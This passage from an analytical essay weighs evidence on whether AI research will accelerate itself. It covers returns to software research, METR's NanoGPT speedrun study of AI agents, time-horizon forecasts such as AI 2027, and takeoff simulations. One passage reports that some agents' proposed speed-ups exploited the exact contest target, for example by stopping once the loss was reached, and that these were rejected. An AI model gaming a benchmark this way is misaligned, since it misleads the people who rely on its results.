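Distinguishing an r of 1.26 from an r of 1 requires knowing the ratio of the two growth rates to within about a fifth, and nobody can measure either rate that well. Tadepalli uses a range of 0.42 to 2.02 a year for efficiency growth and 0.64 to 1.15 for effort growth. Combining the extremes gives values of r from about 0.4 to 3.2. When Tadepalli drew values at random from distributions based on the published evidence, r was above 1 in 56 per cent of cases.

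A range that includes 1 is therefore not evidence that r is close to 1. Tadepalli's range is consistent with software progress either slowing sharply or accelerating quickly once AI takes over the research. The two ranges that are entirely above 1 are no more reliable than the others. The one for SAT solvers uses the borrowed doubling time, and the one for language models uses counts of published papers.

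The estimates also measure different things. The feedback loop described earlier depends on how efficiently AI systems run. The chess estimate measures how efficiently a program runs, while Tadepalli pools one estimate of how efficiently language models run with three based on training. The vision estimates measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how much data training needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, therefore cautions against reading much into whether the vision and reinforcement-learning estimates fall above or below 1. It gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best. That weighting is reasonable on data quality alone, but chess programs are very different from language models.

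### What the counts leave out

Ho and Whitfill criticize all of this evidence, including their own. A count of papers on language models misses work in other fields that language models depend on. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information bypass parts of a network, an idea that owes much to computer vision research. Counting all vision papers would solve this problem but add a lot of research that did nothing for language models.

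Paper counts are also a poor measure of the computing power that researchers used, so Ho and Whitfill made another estimate of r from OpenAI data for 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, and staff at about 0.85. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, based on OpenAI's budget, so research effort grew at about 1.15, or 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency tripling every year, r comes to about 0.96, half the value from paper counts.

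This measure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out everyone outside OpenAI. Academic researchers also contribute ideas, and their numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that outside ideas may matter less than they appear to, since academics can seldom test them at the scale of a frontier model. However, the compute figure measures spending, and chips became cheaper over the period, so the amount of compute grew faster than 1.3 and r should be lower.

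The choice of efficiency estimate matters just as much. Ho and Whitfill assumed that efficiency had grown at a constant rate, though reasoning models may have sped it up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier estimates of r used figures for software progress that were too low. With the same growth in effort, efficiency growth of tenfold a year would put r at 2.0, while growth of 1.5-fold would put it at 0.35. The essay also says that these analyses ignored improvements that help only in large training runs. If researchers can't find or use such improvements without more chips, a higher r is a weaker reason to expect acceleration with a fixed supply of chips.

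All of these values come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. If the stock of chips were fixed and compute accounted for two thirds of research effort, the Cobb-Douglas threshold calculated earlier would be an r of 3, well above all the central estimates for machine learning. Eth and Davidson make a milder correction, lowering their range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. They reason that researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of computing, which they couldn't do if the scale stopped growing. They expect r to be nearer the top of the range if progress can come from better prompting and from software built around existing models, since both need little computing power to test.

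Even with better data, the equation might not apply to AI research. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but AI forecasters apply it to a research workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation also represents better AI as a larger number of identical researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that an unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little, so a model that only counts researchers may omit the most important factor, which is how capable they are.

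### The experiments that could help

Ho and Whitfill conclude that analysing the existing records again will teach forecasters little, and that experiments would now teach them more. One experiment would separate the contribution of better data from that of better methods, as Patel and Han later did on a small scale. Another, like the laboratory trials that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would allocate computing power to researchers at random and compare how much they improve their algorithms. This would address the problem that Erdil and colleagues couldn't solve for chess, because the resources researchers got wouldn't depend on how promising their work looked.

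They also want to know how well a method's performance in small training runs predicts its performance in large ones. Checking this at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford. Even randomly allocating compute would test only the budgets that somebody was willing to try, and would provide little evidence about a laboratory with a thousand times as much AI labour.

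### The price of a one per cent improvement

Outsiders can come closest to such an experiment by studying public contests. In an April note, METR (2026) explains that such contests are most informative when the task resembles real AI research, many people have already worked on it, and AI agents can compete on similar terms. The NanoGPT speedrun meets these conditions fairly well. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of loss as quickly as possible on eight specified chips, and they can change almost anything about the training method.

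Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 recorded steps. In a July study, METR (2026) estimated how much human effort this had taken. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had together taken about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, then scaled up its estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, for the whole contest.

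These figures are rough. The AI judge estimated that one record took about seven hours, but the contestant reported spending 40, mostly on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code. The early records cost only about $200 per 1 per cent, but contestants were mostly importing techniques that others had already developed, and the estimate excludes the cost of developing them.

Over the later part of the contest, the effort needed for a 1 per cent improvement hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, that means a β of about 0, or no rise in difficulty. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The two contestants suggested that the effort had stayed stable because their tools and intuition were improving while good ideas were getting harder to find. If so, a β of 0 understates the rise in difficulty.

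The same figures show that r is hard to estimate from a short history. By record 19, contestants had put in about $50,000 worth of work, and by record 82 the total had risen fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings of cumulative effort. Training time fell by 57 per cent over the same period, or 1.2 doublings of efficiency, so r was about 0.5. If each further 1 per cent continues to cost $2,500, a doubling of efficiency will cost about $173,000, and the next doubling of cumulative effort, from $250,000 to $500,000, will bring 1.4 doublings of efficiency. The measured r would then rise from about 0.5 to 1.4, although the work had become no easier. The early value is low because the running total is small when a contest has just begun, so it doubles after very little work. Adding the earlier research that contestants drew on would enlarge the total and raise r.

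### How six AI models compared

METR used the cost of human research as a benchmark for AI agents working alone. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. An agent's cost includes the chips it uses for experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the total in most runs.

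Six models each started from record 78, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR repeated the measurements and found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1 per cent. These gains are about as large as those from one or two typical human records.

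The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the two leading models' ideas were good enough to accept. The best came from GPT-5.5, which examined its own training logs and found a better way for the program to load its data. Many of the other ideas were small changes to settings. Some of the rejected ones saved time only by exploiting the exact target, for example by stopping as soon as the loss reached it.

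The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. If people could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If that gain cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The ranking of strong and weak models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

These results date quickly. The AI news site The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and AI developers have released stronger models since then. The rise from nothing for GPT-5 to $2,300 for GPT-5.5 is probably a better guide to the present than any single score. METR also measured only agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. A person who knows which parts of the job to hand over might do much better than the person or the AI could alone, though an earlier METR experiment found that AI assistance can slow people down.

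### Picking the low apples first

An agent that beats a human researcher on a $1,000 budget may not beat ten researchers when it is run ten times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples eventually. A robot picks faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height.

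Let h be the share of the apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on people and on AI, and f_H and f_A the rates at which each finds apples. Then

apples left = h e^(−f_H x_H − f_A x_A) + (1−h) e^(−f_H x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that both AI and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. In the table's invented example, half of the improvements are within AI's reach, and AI finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. People find about 10 per cent of the remaining improvements for each unit of money.

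| Budget | Found by people alone | Found by AI alone | Found with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 14 | 75% | 50% | 83% |

AI finds far more improvements than people at first, but people catch up at a budget of about seven units, the expenditure horizon. Doubling the AI budget from there adds nothing, while doubling the human budget raises the share of improvements found from 50 to 75 per cent. The best plan is to spend the first 2.2 units on AI and the rest on people. Once people take over, they find the same share of the remaining improvements per dollar as they would have without AI. In this model, AI gives progress a one-off jump but doesn't change its later pace.

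A forecaster who divides growth rates could easily misread such a jump. Efficiency would rise quickly for a short time after each new AI model, so r would look high if the measurement included that period. Each stronger model can reach a higher level of efficiency, so a series of releases might look like smooth progress over a longer period. Acceleration sustains itself only if each generation of AI raises the level the next can reach by more than its own level rose. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements are left to find, which the record of human research doesn't show.

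Cunningham and Shetty had some evidence for the pattern when they wrote in spring 2026. An agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and found about 20 that worked, for a total gain of 11 per cent. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT contest, two improvements credited to AI systems had each saved about 1 per cent, while Muon, a human-designed method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, had saved 21 per cent.

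The model is simple, and some of its assumptions could make AI look weaker than it is. It treats the apples as independent, but one discovery often makes others possible, including some that AI could reach. It also leaves out any help that AI gives to people. An agent's score also depends on who has already looked for improvements. Record 78 included some earlier improvements by AI, so the six models that METR tested may have found fewer easy gains than they would have in code that only people had worked on.

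### What a two-minute training run can show

Ideas developed on small models can be useful for training frontier models. The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT contest, and developers have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Such a contest can therefore show that AI can find the kind of improvements laboratories use, and whether newer models find more of them.

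The NanoGPT speedrun is much less useful for deciding whether computing power holds research back. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, while METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on a test to learn how much a change to frontier pre-training helps. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. For the same person at a leading laboratory, the bottleneck might have been computing power.

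The fixed target also excludes improvements that help mainly in larger runs, which made up most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A contestant who found one would see little benefit and might discard it. But the contest also rewards changes that help only this model. The contest's maintainer considered many of the agents' adjustments less useful for other models, so a 1 per cent improvement in the recorded time may mean less than a 1 per cent improvement for the field.

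AI might also do better on other parts of the work. Cunningham and Shetty expect pre-training to be hard for agents, because it takes so long to find out whether a change works at scale. They expect faster progress on prompts and on the software around a model, where each attempt is cheap. METR would ideally measure expenditure horizons on several hard problems, because developers may have trained their models on the NanoGPT task. It would also be useful to run the speedrun at several model sizes, to see whether a 1 per cent improvement costs more as models get larger.

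## How far published forecasts move when the judgment changes

A published forecast is usually a date or a probability, which doesn't show how much it depends on the judgment about returns. Some forecasters also publish their assumptions, so that others can change one and see how far the forecast moves. It can move by a decade. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff gave a median date of around 2040 for AI that transforms the economy. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some key parameters in Davidson's model were badly off, and that correcting them brings the median forward to about 2030.

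### Extending the time-horizon trend

Small errors in a growth rate matter more than large errors in the starting point. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. On that trend, reaching a one-month horizon would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. If o1's true horizon had been twice as long, the date would come forward by only one doubling, or seven months, whereas halving the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years.

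*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extends the same trend to estimate when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In the AI 2027 scenario, which the forecast supports, this system arrives in 2027. The forecast starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months on METR's tasks. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

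They also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that it would stay the same, a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last, and a 10 per cent chance that each would take 10 per cent longer. The table shows how many years each pattern takes to reach three horizons, using their central values and counting 2,000 working hours as a year. It leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research and any extra time needed to make the system fast and cheap.

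| Doubling times | Years to a 1.5-month horizon | Years to a 10-year horizon | Years to a 1,200-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Constant at 4.5 months | 3.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Each 10% longer than the last | 5.9 | 14 | 30 |

Changing only the pattern moves the date for a ten-year horizon by eleven years. In the top row, the choice of target hardly changes the date, because the doubling times add up to at most 45 months, however many doublings there are.

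The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this one of the main objections to the forecast. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. Titotal also found two accelerating curves that fit METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past data, but they defended the accelerating one. They mainly argue that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which it could reach with a finite amount of effective compute only if the doublings sped up. They also argue that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two. They now think they should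 have given acceleration a probability of more than 45 per cent.

The argument from infinite horizons shows at most that the doublings must speed up eventually, not that they had begun to by 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right figure. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves noted that METR grades AI by its success rate, not by whether it beats people, so even a system that outperforms everyone might keep a finite horizon. In May 2025, Lifland partly dealt with the timing problem by making acceleration less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which pushed the median back five months.

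The horizon can also accelerate even if research has diminishing returns. Each doubling of effective compute might take more research than the last and still add more to the horizon. A forecaster who uses this scale therefore needs separate judgments about how hard the research gets and how much each gain in effective compute adds to the horizon.

### What the corrections did to the date

The largest change in the May 2025 revision concerned diminishing returns. Lifland began to model the growth of research labour, combined it with computing power into a measure of total research effort, and assumed that each doubling of the total brings the same amount of progress. In the time-horizon method, this made the median date for a superhuman coder 13 months later. Together with the smaller revisions, it moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029. The same change added eight months in a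 second method, which estimates how long AI needs to get from strong scores on a set of research tasks to real work at a leading company.

Fixing a mistake in the code also moved the forecast's median about nine months later. The forecast assumes that AI gradually speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. For example, if AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway through was meant to be 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The forecasters found the error because of Titotal's critique.

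Together, these changes put the median at November 2029, 27 months later than the original forecast. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Since no new AI results prompted these revisions, they fairly indicate how much a careful forecast can depend on modelling choices. The judgment about diminishing returns accounted for about half of the shift. In December 2025 the group replaced the whole model with its AI Futures Model. While preparing it, they said its dates would be later overall than the original's, even though they had become more confident that horizon growth would accelerate.

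### If computing power grows more slowly

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that growth in computing power would slow by half from 2029. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined what a slowdown would do to the trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that experimental compute is the only input that limits research. If training and experimental compute grow together at a rate g_C, the horizon grows at the rate

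g_H = κ(1 + r) g_C

where κ (kappa) is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and r for the better methods that more experiments bring.

Using this equation doesn't require an estimate of r. The horizon and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so dividing the horizon's growth rate by that of computing power gives κ(1 + r) as a single number. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the horizon's growth rate also halves, whatever the value of r.

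Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years because the horizon is shorter at that level, so more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown.

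To check the constant κ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less so once they corrected for how much text each model had trained on. They acknowledge that two families are not much evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

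The assumption about research labour matters more. By treating experimental compute as the only limit, the model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues say the forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does. In an appendix they add researchers as a second input, and the forecast then depends on the returns to research, r. Suppose labour and experimental compute have equal weight and had been growing equally fast, and then the growth of computing power halves while labour growth stays the same. Horizon growth falls to 58 per cent of its old rate if r is 0.5, and to 67 per cent if r is 2. The fall would be smaller if AI systems expanded the supply of labour faster than before.

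### After AI takes over the research

Davidson and Houlden start at the point where AI does all the research, which is where Whitfill and colleagues stop. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast, while the company's computing power stays fixed. They simulate the result many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

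| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of doubling research labour on the pace of progress (elasticity) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Their r counts only research labour, which has half the weight in research effort, so a value of 1.2 corresponds to an r of 2.4 in the Jones equation. The threshold in that equation is 2 when the supply of chips is fixed.

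The simulations gave a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and an 18 per cent chance that at least ten years would. The chances of the same progress happening within four months were 41 and 12 per cent. A year of progress here means the progress that better software and more computing power together produced in a recent year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

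A calculation that leaves out r gives almost the same headline figure. If software progress jumps to a new pace and stays there, fitting six years of progress at the old pace into one year takes an initial speed-up of at least six. Davidson and Houlden treat equal proportional changes as equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 8 has the same chance as one between 8 and 32. This gives a speed-up above six a 60 per cent chance, close to the 57 per cent in the simulations. High values of r make some simulated runs faster and low values make others slower, and over a year these effects nearly cancel.

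If the pace of progress stayed constant, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21 per cent, half the simulated figure. The returns to research therefore matter most for the extreme outcomes, while the more moderate headline forecast depends mainly on the size of the initial jump.

Evidence for the jump comes mostly from AI researchers' stated expectations. Five researchers estimated how much faster overall progress would be. Their answers imply that software progress would speed up by a factor of about 10 when they were asked directly, and 28 when they judged each source of improvement separately. Another set of interviews, about working with less computing power, implies a factor of 21, and a simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. If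 they had centred an equally wide range on 16, the constant-pace calculation would give 85 per cent instead of 60.

Their central value for r started with an estimate from computer vision, which they adjusted five times.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better methods also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
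| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger machines to develop new methods for | 1.7 |
| Research gets harder before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The adjustments largely offset one another, but each one is big enough to change the conclusion. Without the doubling for capability, r would end at 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. Without the correction for larger machines, r would end at 2.1. The evidence behind each step is thin. The doubling, for example, is a compromise between a factor of 1.7, estimated from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, estimated from studies of human productivity.

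These probabilities apply only if AI takes over the research, so they can't be compared directly with forecasts for a particular year. In a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. If a threefold acceleration has a 57 per cent chance once AI does the research, the experts' answer is consistent with a 35 per cent chance that AI takes over the research in time, and the superforecasters' answer with a 14 per cent chance. Both groups answered before the acceleration measured in 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

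### Rough guesses in a detailed model

Some readers of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that its 40 pages, equations and simulation make it seem to rest on strong evidence, although several of its inputs are guesses from a handful of people. They singled out the estimate of how much room is left for improvement, where the paper gives no reason why one factor should be at most 300 rather than 3,000.

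Davidson replied that the model itself is only four lines of code. Most of the paper estimates each input in several ways, and the simulation shows what those estimates imply together. Anyone who disagrees with the estimates can put in other numbers. He accepted that the room for improvement was especially uncertain and that a wider range would make very fast outcomes more likely. The paper also calls itself a back-of-the-envelope calculation and tells readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

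The reply is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the objection still applies to the probabilities. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump at about 60 per cent. That figure depends entirely on where 1 falls in their range from 0.4 to 3.6. If they had centred an equally wide range on 0.9 instead of 1.2, the chance would be 45 per cent, and they cite no evidence that could distinguish the two values. The simulation is more useful for comparing assumptions than for estimating probabilities.

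Titotal raised a similar concern about the AI 2027 forecast, arguing that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good match to past data. Titotal recommended making plans that work under extreme uncertainty instead. The forecasters answered that people can't avoid relying on some view of the future. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how soon AI will do legal work, even without a numerical forecast. The forecasters think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. In December 2025 they added a notice to the forecast that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

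Both sides have a point, because the model's usefulness depends on the decision. A plan that makes sense whether superhuman coders arrive in 2027 or 2035 can be made without the model. When a decision depends on the arrival date, the 27-month revision is a better guide to the forecast's reliability than its median date.

### Which uncertainty matters most

Tadepalli also used random draws, but to find out which measurement would do most to settle the question. The model's efficiency condition is met if r is above 1, and the central estimate of r is 1.07. Tadepalli calculates a matching figure for the capability condition, which concerns how fast AI takes over human research tasks. That figure also has to be above 1.

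Since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, Tadepalli infers the share that people still do from METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Among METR's longer tasks, the share of total working time in tasks above a given length falls by about 60 per cent each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The capability returns are

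r_C = k s g_H / ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here k is 1.31 and measures how quickly long tasks become rare. The horizon grows at a continuous rate g_H of 1.93 a year, and the share of that growth due to better methods, s, is 46 per cent. Research staff grow at a rate g_R of 0.86. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is 0.61. With these values r_C is about 3.45, well above the threshold.

That margin is less secure than it looks, because the value of k comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took more than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. If σ is also zero, so that the slowest tasks hold up everything else, r_C falls to about 0.5.

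Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. The 49 per cent is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

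To compare the inputs, Tadepalli calculated a Sobol index for each, which is the share of the uncertainty about an outcome that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's exact value. For a yes-or-no outcome, statisticians measure uncertainty by multiplying the probability of yes by the probability of no. At a probability of 49 per cent, the product is about 0.25, close to its maximum, and it is zero when the answer is certain.

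Suppose someone learns the true rate of efficiency growth. If it is in the slowest fifth of the draws, acceleration never happens and no uncertainty remains. If it is in the fastest fifth, acceleration happens in 85 per cent of cases, and the product falls to 0.13. Averaged over all possible rates, the product falls from 0.25 to about 0.14, a drop of 45 per cent, so the index for efficiency growth is 0.45.

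The index for the growth of research effort is 0.11, and no other input's is above 0.02. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove only 24 per cent of the uncertainty. The remaining 31 per cent depends on efficiency growth in combination with the other inputs. A rate of efficiency growth that is enough when effort grows slowly may be too little when effort grows fast.

An input's Sobol index depends on how wide a range the forecaster gives it and how the model uses it. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth spans almost a factor of five, while the range for effort spans less than a factor of two. A wider range for effort would raise its index. Experimental compute might be the biggest obstacle to acceleration, but it has no index because the model leaves it out. The model also assumes that AI never fully automates research, and it counts superhuman research judgment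 only as a gain in efficiency.

The finding about efficiency still seems sound, because the published estimates do disagree that much. If Tadepalli's average left out the lowest of its four estimates and shared that weight among the other three, r would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26. By a rough calculation, the efficiency condition would then hold in about 70 per cent of draws instead of 56.

### A verdict that one input reverses

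Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration in 2026. They used their three-term condition, which includes r, and measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. Judging by the link between training compute and ECI scores, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which takes a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

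The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent.

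The threefold figure for efficiency covers only pre-training. Replacing it with Ho's tenfold estimate for all of training, and leaving everything else unchanged, raises r from 1 to 2.1 and lowers the gain needed from 15 to about 7 per cent per point. The estimated gain of 9 per cent exceeds that, so the same calculation now implies that AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration.

The table extends the comparison to other rates of efficiency growth. The last two columns give the product of the three elasticities, which must be above 1. One column uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, and the other uses a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

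| Efficiency growth per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Product if AI makes research 4 times as productive | Product if AI makes research twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 7-fold | 9% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The verdict changes at about sevenfold growth, well inside Ho's range of 2 to 50, but only if the fourfold gain is right. Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely an overestimate. It also comes from engineers judging their own work, which is only one part of research. If labour makes up a third of research effort and computing power the rest, a fourfold gain in labour adds only about 3 per cent per point, and no row of the table reaches the threshold.

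Changing only the efficiency estimate also makes the figures hard to reconcile. At 6.5 ECI points per unit of continuous growth, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would mean that better methods alone add 15 points a year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over more than a year, and some of that presumably came from larger training runs. Either methods at Anthropic improved less than tenfold a year, or each gain in efficiency adds fewer points than the calculation assumes. Both possibilities would raise the threshold again.

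The estimate for research effort may also be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues kept it at threefold a year because they didn't know how much laboratories spend on AI labour, although OpenAI had reported the 100-fold rise in its share of research compute. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the product would be below 1 even with tenfold efficiency growth.

The result could also move the other way, because the 9 per cent figure is an average over 16 points and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold even when efficiency only triples each year.

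## Does a flattening curve describe frontier machine learning?

Someone who believes AI research is near the top of an S-curve expects each additional unit of effort to produce less progress. Testing that belief requires a measure of progress whose maximum is far above current scores, and a plot of progress against effort as well as time. The forecaster also has to distinguish the curve of one method from the curve of the whole field, and check whether the data could show a bend if there were one. It also helps to have some idea how far away the limit is. In late 2024 many observers decided that the curve had flattened, but most of these checks would have given them reason to doubt it.

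### The plateau of 2024

*It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, collected signs that scaling up pretraining was yielding smaller gains. The three leading laboratories had stopped releasing models much larger than their previous ones, and journalists reported that all three had been disappointed by recent large training runs. OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, called Orion, improved on it by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

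OpenAI has since published figures that partly support this. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured after pre-training alone. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

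Plotted against time, that looks like the top of an S-curve, but it looks different plotted against effort because OpenAI wasn't making its pre-training runs steadily larger. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it, according to Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of the size the earlier trend called for would have required at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

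Public releases can also understate progress. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had successfully trained its large model Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of selling it, used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An outsider who plotted only released models would have had no point for Opus and might have inferred that its training had failed.

Some of the disappointment was justified, though, because GPT-4.5, a much larger model, lowered the loss only to about 0.876. But gains from more training compute are expected to shrink when the method is fixed, and this is weak evidence about how hard it was to find better methods.

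### One method's curve and the field's

Developers found such a method while pre-training was not improving. They began to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which improves a model without changing its pre-training loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compares the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

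| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A forecaster watching only the loss would have seen no progress between GPT-4o and o3, even though the index rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both reasoning models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

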